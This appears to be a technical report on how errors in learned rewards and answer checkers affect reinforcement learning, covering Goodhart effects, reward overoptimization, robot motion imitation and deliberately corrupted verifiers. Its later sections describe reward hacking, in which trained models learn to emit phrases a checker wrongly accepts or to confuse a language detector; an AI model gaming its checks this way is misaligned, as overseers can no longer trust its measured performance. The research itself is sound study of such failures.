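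Smith and Winkler adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, which in this example means multiplying it by the reliability ratio. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat. However, the adjustment changes which output the policy picks only when reliability varies, because multiplying every score by the same ratio leaves their order unchanged. Suppose one output scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. If true values again have mean 0 and variance 1, the reliability ratios are 0.25 and 0.8, and the expected true values are 0.75 and 1.6. A policy trained on the raw scores picks the first output, which is probably worse.

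Fixed errors of this kind therefore draw a policy towards the outputs that the reward model scores least reliably. When the reward is based on squared distance, target noise that is redrawn each time instead pushes the policy away from noisy situations, because the variance of the noise lowers their average reward.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The halving depends on bell-shaped errors. Suppose instead that 99% of the errors are zero and the rest are +10 or −10 with equal probability. The variance is still 1, but a candidate with an error of +10 outscores all the accurately scored ones, however ordinary its true value. The table gives the average true value of the highest-scoring candidate.

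| Candidates | No errors | Bell-shaped errors | Rare errors of ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

When errors are rare but large, searching 1,000 candidates instead of 100 leads to a worse choice, because at least one candidate almost certainly has an error of +10. The value of the choice recovers at 10,000 candidates only because about 50 of them then have that error, and the policy can pick the best of those.

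A heavy-tailed distribution has no maximum, and its chance of exceeding a level x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so a longer search keeps finding larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails than they do, the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

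Developers often try to limit such damage with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model before training. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a policy behaves as before except that one output in 100,000 has an error of at least a million. Its average reward rises by at least 10. If the errors are made rarer and larger, the reward can rise by any amount with an arbitrarily small penalty and almost no change in true value. The proof shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not produce them.

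If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, and the true values have no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit. Light tails are not enough without independence, as Kwa and colleagues show with a small example. True values follow a standard bell curve, and the score is exact except for mediocre outputs with true values between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. The error averages to zero at every true value. But very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre outputs, because an error with a standard deviation of 2 reaches extreme levels far more often than a true value with a standard deviation of 1. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs above it goes to zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formal treatment that does not assume independence.

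Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models. The larger model's scores for texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores for random strings of text gave a less clear result. They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, so they could not rule out rare, very large errors.

### A reward that rises and then falls

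Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy optimizes a frozen reward model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, so that they knew the "true" reward of every output. They used its judgments on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they either trained a policy on a smaller model's scores or generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score.

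At first, both methods raised the true reward, but with further optimization it fell. For picking the best of many answers, the results followed the formula

true reward = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For trained policies, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

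Independent, bell-shaped errors can't cause the fall, because under them a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. In this effect, optimization leads to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the relationship the model learned no longer holds for them. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but stop improving beyond some length. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depend on the true values.

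Training the reward model on more comparisons reduced the problem. One pass over four times as many comparisons led to substantially higher true reward, whereas four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher true reward than one. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of retraining the reward model k times on fresh ratings during policy training. Under simplifying assumptions, this would raise the policy's final true reward by β × d × log k but would not affect the α term, where they place the regressional effect.

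### Noise in what the reward model sees

In the examples so far, the error is in the score. A reward model can also have an inaccurate representation of the output it scores, which causes ordinary attenuation.

Suppose the true reward is the sum of two features of an answer, accuracy and clarity, which are uncorrelated in the training data. The reward model measures clarity exactly but measures accuracy with a reliability ratio of 0.5. With plenty of exact ratings, least squares gives clarity the correct weight of 1 but gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.

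In this example, a policy can choose any amounts of accuracy and clarity whose squares add up to 1, a simple way to represent limited effort. The best choice under the true reward is 0.71 of each, which earns 1.41. Under the learned reward, the policy chooses 0.45 of accuracy and 0.89 of clarity and earns a true reward of 1.34, about 5% less than the best choice. If the reliability ratio were 0.1, the loss would be about 23%. The calculation assumes that the misreadings average to zero whatever the policy does.

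As in the regression example, the attenuated weight is right for predicting ratings from equally noisy readings, but the policy changes the true accuracy of its answers, which calls for the full weight of 1. Replacing each noisy reading with the best prediction of the true accuracy doesn't help. That turns the error into Berkson error and restores the weight to 1, but the prediction then rises by only half a unit for every unit of real improvement, so the policy faces the same incentive as before. (Instruments and repeated measurements, which later sections cover, can recover the correct weight.)

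Correlation between features makes the bias worse. Suppose the true reward is accuracy alone, and the second feature is length, which adds nothing to the true reward but has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy in the training data. Both features have variance 1, and the reliability ratio for accuracy is again 0.5. Least squares then gives accuracy a weight of 0.43 and length a weight of 0.29, because length carries information about accuracy that the noisy measurement of accuracy lacks. A policy with the same limit on effort puts 0.83 into accuracy and 0.55 into length, and loses 17% of the true reward.

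Noise in the ratings acts like noise in the outcome of a regression, so more data removes its effect. If the rating errors and two uncorrelated features measured without error all have variance 1, each weight has a standard error of about 0.01 after 10,000 ratings. When raters compare two answers, random misclicks shrink the weights, but if the features are normally distributed, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the policy's choice doesn't change. These results require errors that are unrelated to the features. Raters who overrate long answers add to the weight on length, and more ratings from them don't remove this bias. *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (2021) analyses this kind of bias in systems that learn while they act, and finds that it can grow when each situation depends on the one before.

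*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) is the closest published analysis of noisy readings. It studies a program that uses an imperfect model to infer hidden facts, such as a user's goals, and then learns a reward from people's comparisons. The paper derives an upper limit on the error in the learned weights. One part of the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, while another depends on the inference errors and doesn't shrink as comparisons are added. In simulations with 10 to 50,000 comparisons, more comparisons made the weights more accurate, but for a given number of comparisons, larger inference errors generally led to larger errors in the weights. The result doesn't directly confirm the figure of 5%, because an upper limit doesn't show how much bias remains in a particular case and the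 inference errors need not be classical.

### Low test error and high regret

Designers usually check a reward model by measuring its average error on test data. The relevant loss is the policy's regret, the true reward it gives up compared with the best policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But it also proves that for any fixed level of test error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

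For given test data, a low enough average reward error makes the regret as small as desired, but no single error level is low enough for all data. If the test data cover one situation with a finite list of outputs, and each output makes up at least a share p of the data, then the output with the highest learned reward has a regret of at most δ/p, where δ is the average size of the reward error on that data. With δ = 0.001 and p = 0.01, the regret can't exceed 0.1. If the rarest output appears only once in 10,000 cases, the same δ allows a regret of up to 10.

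According to the lay summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, the dangerous data are those that miss important scenarios. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalizes departures from a reference policy, as is common in training on human feedback.

Bounds are much tighter when they measure the reward error on the situations and actions that the trained policy encounters. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) proves that the gap between a policy's true and predicted value is no larger than the total reward error expected along its path. In *RIME* (2024), an average error of δ on the situations and actions the policy encounters leads to an average error of at most δ ÷ (1 − γ) in its estimated long-run reward, where γ is the weight of each later step relative to the one before. With δ =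 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 1. But a designer who tests a reward model before training the policy doesn't know which situations the policy will encounter. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore assesses reward models by the true value of the resulting policy as well as by their prediction error.

### Errors that are harmless or helpful

The worst case occurs only if training leads the policy to the errors. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) find that some errors make no difference to a policy-gradient method and others speed up learning.

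In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives each output a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes each score at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

An output with a reward below the starting average loses probability, so an error that lowers its reward further usually doesn't matter unless it is one of the best outputs. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, because an output's probability multiplies its update.

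The reward errors that help training involve mediocre outputs. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.80. The policy's score for the best output rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018, while its score for the mediocre one rises at 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16, about nine times as fast. The policy comes to produce mostly the mediocre output, and progress towards the best one nearly stops. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output is above average, and the policy learns to produce it without first settling on the mediocre one.

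Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by the helpful error grows without limit as the starting probability of the best output approaches zero. The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, very small steps and outputs that share no features, with one best output, one mediocre output and the rest below the starting average. Under these conditions, the error changes how fast the policy improves, but a policy trained on the true reward would eventually reach the best output too. If the features of the best and mediocre outputs point in opposing directions, a policy trained on the true reward may never reach the best output. The same mechanism can make an error harmful. Wrongly giving a bad output a middling reward can delay training even though the best output still has the highest reward.

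These results are compatible with those of Fluri and colleagues because they concern limited training from a particular starting policy. The guarantee for improbable outputs requires much smaller starting probabilities as training gets longer. If errors have size at most 1 and feature vectors have length at most 1, the policy is guaranteed to stay within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the one trained on true rewards if the wrongly scored outputs have a combined starting probability below 0.02 ÷ e^(10 × training time). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. The limit is about one in a million for a training time of 1 and one in 24 billion for a training time of 2. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, but it gives no useful guarantee for long training, during which a policy may also learn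 to trigger an answer checker's mistakes.

Shang and colleagues tested whether the theory is useful in practice by training four small language models with 13 reward models each. Another reward model supplied the "true" reward. The usual accuracy measure counts every wrongly ordered pair of answers as an error. Their version ignores wrong orderings in which the inferior answer still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than the usual measure did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

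They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for following each one could leave the policy following only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. In some other cases with one easy instruction, giving half the reward for each taught both quickly, even where rewarding only full success failed.

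## Experiments with robots that imitate noisy motion targets

Many robots learn to move by imitating a recorded human movement or a movement in a generated video, which roboticists call the reference. The reference is the observed target in the reward and usually also an input to the policy. According to the earlier calculations, errors in the reward's target should have different effects from errors in the policy's input. Most published noise tests disturb only the input.

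### Noise in a generated path

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GENFLOWRL*, train simulated robot arms on tasks such as pouring from a mug and folding a cloth. A video-generation model, adapted for the purpose, produces the paths that points on the object should follow across the camera image. The reward program reduces these paths to two quantities per step: how far the object has moved since the first frame, and how far it has turned. It then compares them with the same quantities for the object that the robot is moving:

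path reward = 1 − (squared difference ÷ C), with a minimum of 0

where C sets how much error the reward tolerates. Within that tolerance, the reward is a squared distance. The model generates a new path for each attempt, and the same path goes to both the reward and the policy. By the earlier calculation, a policy in this position should learn to copy the path, including its errors.

The rest of the reward limits the harm from following a wrong path. The robot earns 1 per step once it has completed the task, and at most 1 per step before that, even if it matches the path perfectly. Following a wrong path therefore never earns more per step than finishing the task.

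To test robustness, Yu and colleagues added artificial noise to the generated paths. The noise has two components: a random walk, in which small random errors accumulate at each step, and drift, which moves the end of the path away from its correct position. At the largest setting, drift moves the end by 20 pixels or more in images 480 pixels wide. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Added noise | Pick and place | Pouring | Opening | Folding | Pivoting | Mean |
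|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 95 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Random walk ×1 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| Random walk ×4 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 75 | 80 | 86 |
| Random walk ×2, drift ×1 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 85 | 86 |
| Random walk ×2, drift ×2 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 65 | 75 | 77 |

Doubling the drift lowered the mean by 9 points, while quadrupling the random walk lowered it by 3. The evidence for a difference between the two effects is not strong, because no row has drift alone and the paper doesn't give the number of attempts. Every rate is a multiple of 5, which is consistent with 20 attempts per task. If each row had 100 attempts, the standard error of a 9-point gap would be about 5 points.

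The noise almost certainly reached only the policy's input, and only after training. Yu and colleagues describe the policy as already trained, and the first row's rates are identical to those of the finished policies in their main results. Rewards have no effect on a policy that has stopped learning. The test therefore measures how well a trained policy handles noisy input, but doesn't show what a policy learns from noisy targets.

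The same limit applies to the comparison with the generator's natural errors. The policies' mean success was 97% when they received paths taken from expert demonstrations and 90% when they received generated paths. Mean success for a rival system, which learned by copying actions without a reward, fell from 88% to 69%. Much of that fall came from cloth folding, where success dropped from 90% to 35%.

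### Jitter and drift

Strictly, jitter is an error drawn independently at every step, while drift persists or builds up. A calculation made for this report shows why drift should do more harm. Suppose a path has 100 steps, the reward is the negative squared distance at each step, and the robot is too heavy to follow sudden changes, so the errors can only shift its whole path by a constant amount. The best shift is the average error along the path. If the errors are jitter with a standard deviation of 1 cm, most of them cancel and the average is typically 0.1 cm, but if the error is the same 1 cm at every step, the average is 1 cm. A policy with memory can average its input in a similar way.

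A random walk whose final error is typically 1 cm has an average error of about 0.58 cm, so it behaves more like drift than jitter. Cancellation therefore can't explain why the random walk did so little harm in the test by Yu and colleagues. It may have been small compared with the error the tasks tolerate. The drift component also moves the endpoint, which often decides whether an attempt succeeds. Pouring, where the mug must end up in the right place at the right angle, lost 20 points under the largest drift, more than any other task.

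Drift in the target path can last for a whole attempt but change from one attempt to the next. If it averages to zero across attempts, it counts as fresh noise in the reward. If a generator always ends the path too far to the left, that error does not average out.

Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, separate the two kinds of error more cleanly. A single robotic hand fits two parts together, such as a marker pen and its cap, while a camera system estimates where the parts are. In simulation, they disturbed these estimates with either zero-mean noise, redrawn at every step, or a constant offset on top of the usual noise. They scored each attempt by adding up a reward for bringing the parts together. On the marker task, the policy scored 1,280 in their standard test, 964 with zero-mean noise of 3 cm, and 671 with an offset of 3 cm. A policy without any camera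 estimates scored 338. On a syringe task, large offsets pushed the score below that of the policy without camera estimates.

The policy has a memory and receives about 300 estimates during a 20-second attempt, so it has plenty of opportunity to average out the zero-mean noise. But it trained with zero-mean noise of 1 cm and apparently never with a constant offset in the estimates, so some of the difference may reflect practice. The experiment also tests errors in the policy's inputs rather than in its reward targets, since the added errors changed where the policy perceived the parts to be but not the reward it had learned from.

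### Weights for unreliable body parts

The GenMimic system in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* gives less weight to the lower body, which is often wrong in generated videos of people. Its exponential reward uses a weighted average of the squared distances between points on the robot and the matching points in the reference. The weights are 4 for the hands and head, 2 for the rest of the upper body and 1 for the lower body.

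These weights resemble a standard statistical correction for unequal noise, weighting each measurement by one over the variance of its error. The numbers 4, 2 and 1 would be right if the error variance of the lower body were twice that of the rest of the upper body and four times that of the hands and head. But the researchers set the weights manually instead of deriving them from measured errors, partly because the hands matter more for most tasks. The weights also matter only when the policy has to trade accuracy in one body part for accuracy in another. A policy that could match every point exactly would copy every stored error, whatever the weights.

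In simulation, the weights raised the success rate on generated videos from 40.0% to 77.4%. Training the policy to treat mirror-image movements alike raised it further, to 86.8%. This is meant to let the policy use one side of the body to make up for errors in the other.

These gains are weak evidence for noise correction, because the same two changes also raised success on clean motion-capture recordings, from 50.0% to 97.7% and then 99.3%. The weights added 48 points on clean references and 37 on noisy ones. If they worked mainly by discounting bad targets, they should have helped more on the noisy references. The policy also trained only on motion capture, so the errors in generated videos never entered its reward. The weighting probably made imitation easier to learn in general, and the better policy then coped better with bad inputs.

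Two further comparisons support this reading. When the policy set its own weights during training, success was 62.0% on generated videos and 67.6% on clean recordings, both lower than with fixed weights. The form of the input also mattered about as much as the reward. When the policy received the reference as joint angles instead of points in space, the fixed weights raised success on generated videos only from 23.8% to 40.4%, and the mirror-image training did not improve it further.

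These figures are for a policy that receives exact information from the simulator. The version that can run on a real robot succeeded on 29.8% of attempts in simulation. On a real humanoid, it reproduced all 12 in-place movements, such as waving and reaching, but succeeded in only about 40% of attempts at movements that involved stepping or turning. The researchers suspect that inaccurate or physically impossible leg movements in the references caused these failures. They suggest adding noise to the reference points during training, with different amounts for different points.

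The policy's input already includes noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm for each reference point, plus an offset of up to 2 cm that changes at the start of each attempt. The reward uses the clean points, so the earlier calculation predicts some undershoot. For a hand whose target position varies along one axis with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the 5 cm noise gives a multiplier of 400 ÷ 425, or about 0.94. This assumes normal distributions and a policy that relies on a single noisy frame; a policy that combines several frames would undershoot less. The paper reports the size of the tracking errors but not their direction, so readers can't tell whether the movements were 6% too small.

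*General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) applies a similar hand-made weight to errors that do enter the reward. To test whether the reference body is balanced, the method measures the horizontal distance between its centre of mass and the point where its feet press on the ground. The further this distance exceeds a threshold, the less the imitation reward counts, down to a fixed minimum. The robot can then keep its balance instead of copying a posture in which it would fall.

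### Errors stored in the reference

A human movement must be adapted to the robot's proportions before the robot can imitate it. This step, called retargeting, introduces errors such as feet sliding or sinking into the floor, legs passing through each other, and joints jumping suddenly. The adapted movement, with its errors, stays the same throughout training and is used in both the reward and the policy's input, so studies that compare retargeting methods come closest to experiments on fixed errors in a distance reward.

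Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, converted 21 recorded movements with four methods and trained a separate policy on each version, using the same training procedure. For 14 of the movements, success was above 98% with every method. For the other seven, success differed greatly between methods. For two dances of about two minutes each, policies trained on the output of one method almost never succeeded in 4,096 simulated attempts, while those trained on the other three succeeded more than 99% of the time. In the failed references, the robot sank into the floor, by 60 cm in one case. For a run with stops and starts, one method produced a reference in which the legs intersected. The policy trained on it succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the best reference.

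These failures are hard to interpret as bias. An attempt counted as a failure if the height of the robot's body strayed too far from the reference, so a robot that dances correctly on the floor fails when the reference sinks far enough below it. Some other differences had little to do with the quality of the movement as a whole. In one turning movement, success in a second simulator rose from 14% to 100% when the same policy started from a slightly later frame.

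In *OmniTrack*, Li, Zhi and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by scoring every policy against the same references. They first trained a policy, which had full access to the simulator's information, to imitate the raw references, then recorded the simulated robot's movements. The simulator enforces the laws of physics, so the recorded movements had no floating or penetration. In the raw references, part of the body penetrated the floor or another body part 20.3% of the time in one collection and 67.7% of the time in a larger one.

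They then trained one set of policies on the raw references and another on the corrected ones. The tests included random pushes, and they measured both success and average error against the raw references.

| Recordings in training | Success, raw | Success, corrected | Error, raw | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 98.1% | 40.9 mm | 38.2 mm |
| 20 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 48.0 mm | 42.9 mm |
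| 40 | 88.2% | 92.6% | 51.0 mm | 44.6 mm |

The policies trained on corrected references stayed closer to the *raw* references than the policies trained on the raw references did. The errors therefore seem mainly to have made the movements harder to learn. If the policies had mainly copied the errors, those trained on the raw references should have stayed closer to them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the input, though, because the correction changed both.

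A policy can copy the error in a stored target only if the robot can reach the target, and a robot can't put its foot under the floor. If the policy minimizes squared distance to a target below the floor, with no other constraints, it will put the foot on the floor. That may well be the true target, in which case the error causes no bias in the foot's position. The error can still disrupt learning. Li and colleagues use exp(−d² ÷ 0.3²) as the reward for body position, where d is the distance from the target in metres. At 60 cm, this reward is about 2% of its maximum and nearly flat, so small improvements barely change it.

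Other studies find similar difficulties. In *SPARK* (2026), progress in learning a side flip stalls for much less time when the reference obeys the laws of motion. *TopoRetarget* (2026) trains robotic hands with the same reward on the output of several retargeting methods. On pen spinning, policies trained with the best references succeed 87.5% of the time, more than 40 percentage points above the rest. In *Chasing Autonomy* (2026), simulated humanoids follow running references more accurately when an optimization step has first made the references physically consistent. These results show that a better reference is easier to follow, but not whether the resulting movement is closer to the one the designer wanted.

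The correction in *OmniTrack* would probably leave in place errors that a robot can copy, because it changes only what the simulated robot can't or doesn't reproduce. For example, if a retargeting method places the hand 5 cm too low throughout a wave, the robot can reproduce the movement exactly, and the calculation for stored targets implies that it should. Its reward, success rate and tracking error would then all look perfect.

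### The direction of the shift

None of these studies measures whether a trained policy is off target in the direction of the reference's error. They report success rates and average distances, which don't show the direction of an error, and they usually measure distance from the flawed reference. Araújo and colleagues come closest to comparing with the true target by asking 20 people which of two converted movements looked more like the original human one. But the participants judged the references, not the movements of the trained policies.

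Researchers usually add known noise only to the policy's input. For example, *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a humanoid controller whose policy receives noisy observations during training. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) varied six design choices one at a time, including how much of the past the policy receives and how its outputs control the joints. They used the same reward and the same set of references for every policy, so they did not test the effect of errors in the reference. No published experiment appears to add known noise to the reference used in the reward while leaving the policy's input clean.

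The robot results are compatible with the calculations, but they test few of the predictions about rewards. As expected, drift and constant offsets did more harm than errors that vary around zero, but these effects were measured in policies that had already finished learning. The retargeting studies put fixed errors into the reward, but the robot can't copy most of them.

A direct test seems feasible on modest hardware, since Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained each policy in about 25 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Researchers could give the policy the clean reference, add errors only to the copy used in the reward, and measure the signed difference between the robot's movement and the clean reference. If the reward's target for a hand is always 5 cm too high, the hand should end up about 5 cm too high, or somewhat less if penalties for effort or balance counteract the shift. Symmetric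 noise of the same size, redrawn at every step, should leave the hand's average position unchanged if no other reward term shifts it.

If the exponential reward of Li and colleagues were applied to one coordinate of one body part, bell-shaped noise of 5 cm would weaken the pull towards the target by only about 8%, which could be hard to detect. Noise of 20 cm would weaken it by about 61%. If an effort penalty favoured smaller movements, the shift towards them should then be large enough to measure.

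## Experiments that corrupt answer-checking rewards on purpose

A right-or-wrong check against an answer key is the simplest distance reward. Researchers can start with a reliable checker, add errors of a chosen kind, and then use the original checker to measure what the policy learned. Unlike most of the robot studies, these experiments put the errors in the reward and leave the policy's input clean. Results without a named source are this report's own calculations.

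### How errors scale the learning signal

If the chance of a checking error depends only on whether the answer is right, a right answer earns on average 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. Learning depends on the gap between these averages, J, which is the same factor that shrinks an effect when yes-or-no outcomes contain errors. With a perfect checker, J is 1. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change the gap, so the average update shrinks to J times its length and keeps its direction if J is positive, but reverses if J is negative.

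GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability c, the chance of a reward, q, is the false-positive rate plus J × c. In a large group, the average gap between the adjusted rewards for correct and incorrect answers is J ÷ √(q(1 − q)). In the earlier example, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7. For a policy that is right 30% of the time, the gap is 0.7 ÷ 0.46, or about 1.5, compared with 2.2 for a perfect checker.

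Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into a model of training. In its simplest form, every answer is either right or wrong and the updates are very small:

rate of change of c = learning rate × J ÷ √(q(1 − q)) × c²(1 − c)²

Only J can be negative here, so the outcome depends on its sign. If J is positive, the policy eventually answers correctly every time. If J is 0, the policy doesn't change systematically, and if J is negative, its accuracy falls to zero. A policy that never finds the right answer (c = 0) can't start learning, whatever the value of J.

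In this model, when J is positive, its size affects how fast the policy learns but not its final accuracy. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps, but under their equation the delay also depends on the type of error. To go from 50% to 99% accuracy, a policy needs about 5.5 times as many steps if the checker rejects half of all right answers, and about 1.5 times as many if it accepts half of all wrong ones.

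The endpoint does depend on J if training penalizes departures from the starting policy. Suppose a policy starts at 20% accuracy, and training maximizes the average reward minus 0.25 times the KL divergence. The best policy multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by e^(J ÷ 0.25). That gives 93% accuracy with a perfect checker but only 65% with J = 0.5. More training can't close this gap, because the noise has weakened the reward relative to the penalty. (The example leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

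### Experiments on coding problems

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program it wrote against a set of tests and then flipped some verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

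| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results switch from improvement to decline where the model predicts, but the model predicts the speed of change less accurately. A J of −0.1 should cause a slow decline, yet the policy lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer answers that exceed the length limit and automatically earn 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. They stopped training too early to show whether the noisy runs with positive J would have caught up with the clean one.

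At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, since errors shrink faster late in training when there are no false negatives. The gap formula gives a better explanation. At a given J, false negatives weaken the signal less than false positives do while the policy is wrong on most attempts, because rewards are rare and their standard deviation is small. The reverse holds once the policy is right more than half the time. At the experiment's 12.8% accuracy and groups of eight answers, the signal is about 25% stronger with false negatives alone than with false positives alone.

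Other evidence on which error does more harm is mixed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, with groups of four answers. At J = 0.5, Qwen3-1.7B reached 82.2% accuracy with false positives and 84.1% with false negatives, compared with 85.6% without errors. For OLMo3-7B, the order was reversed, with 87.4% for false positives and 80.0% for false negatives, compared with 93.5% without errors. The gap formula predicts only a small difference for groups of four, so it doesn't explain the OLMo result. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which used rewards from a model that compares images with text, found that false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did.

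### Flipping single verdicts and whole questions

Other researchers flip the verdicts on all answers to a question together. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which lowered J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. When half of the questions were flipped, the model did not learn, as the theory predicts for J = 0.

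Flipping individual verdicts seems to do more damage than flipping whole groups. According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's use of group averages is probably why. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the whole group is flipped, every answer gets a reward of 1, and the question contributes nothing to the update. If the checker instead flips each verdict independently with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer is rewarded. When only one is, its adjusted reward is +2.6, and the policy shifts towards an arbitrary mistake.

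These shifts cancel on average, but they can make training unstable. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that they used a KL penalty, a fixed amount of training and no limit on the size of each update. In a short follow-up test, restoring the limit raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. So the sign of J predicts the direction of the average update but doesn't guarantee that a particular model will train successfully.

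### Errors tied to a feature of the answer

Real checkers rarely flip verdicts at random. They may reject an unusual format every time, or accept any answer that contains a certain phrase. A policy can learn to avoid the format or produce the phrase, which changes the checker's error rates during training.

Egashira and colleagues tested this on the same decimal sums. Qwen started at about 21% accuracy and OLMo at about 16%. The table gives their accuracy after training, measured with a perfect checker.

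| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word typical of good answers | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word typical of bad answers | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The false negatives did little harm because the policies learned to avoid the rejected format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But if a checker rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy can't avoid the errors and gets no useful signal from those questions.

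The false positives did far more damage. When a checker accepts every answer with a particular feature, the false-positive rate equals the share of wrong answers that have it. This share may be small at first, so J starts close to 1. As the policy learns to produce the feature, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J approaches 0. Nearly every answer then gets a reward of 1, so the reward no longer pushes the policy to improve. With the 10% tolerance, this took about 50 steps.

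Accuracy can stop rising or collapse, depending on what else comes with the rewarded feature. The word typical of good answers appeared at the start of otherwise normal calculations. The other word led the policy to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number, so rewarding the word also rewarded that habit, and the policy lost the ability it had started with.

To find out which features are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo separately with 51 three-word phrases, each found in 5% to 15% of its initial answers. Phrases that appeared in better-than-average answers tended to stop progress early. Phrases that appeared in worse answers usually caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but faded if they were rare. For example, two phrases appeared in about equally bad answers, but the one found in 12.8% of initial answers led to a final accuracy of 2%, while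 the one found in 5.9% led to 89%. By comparison, random false positives at a rate of 50% lowered OLMo's accuracy by only 6 points.

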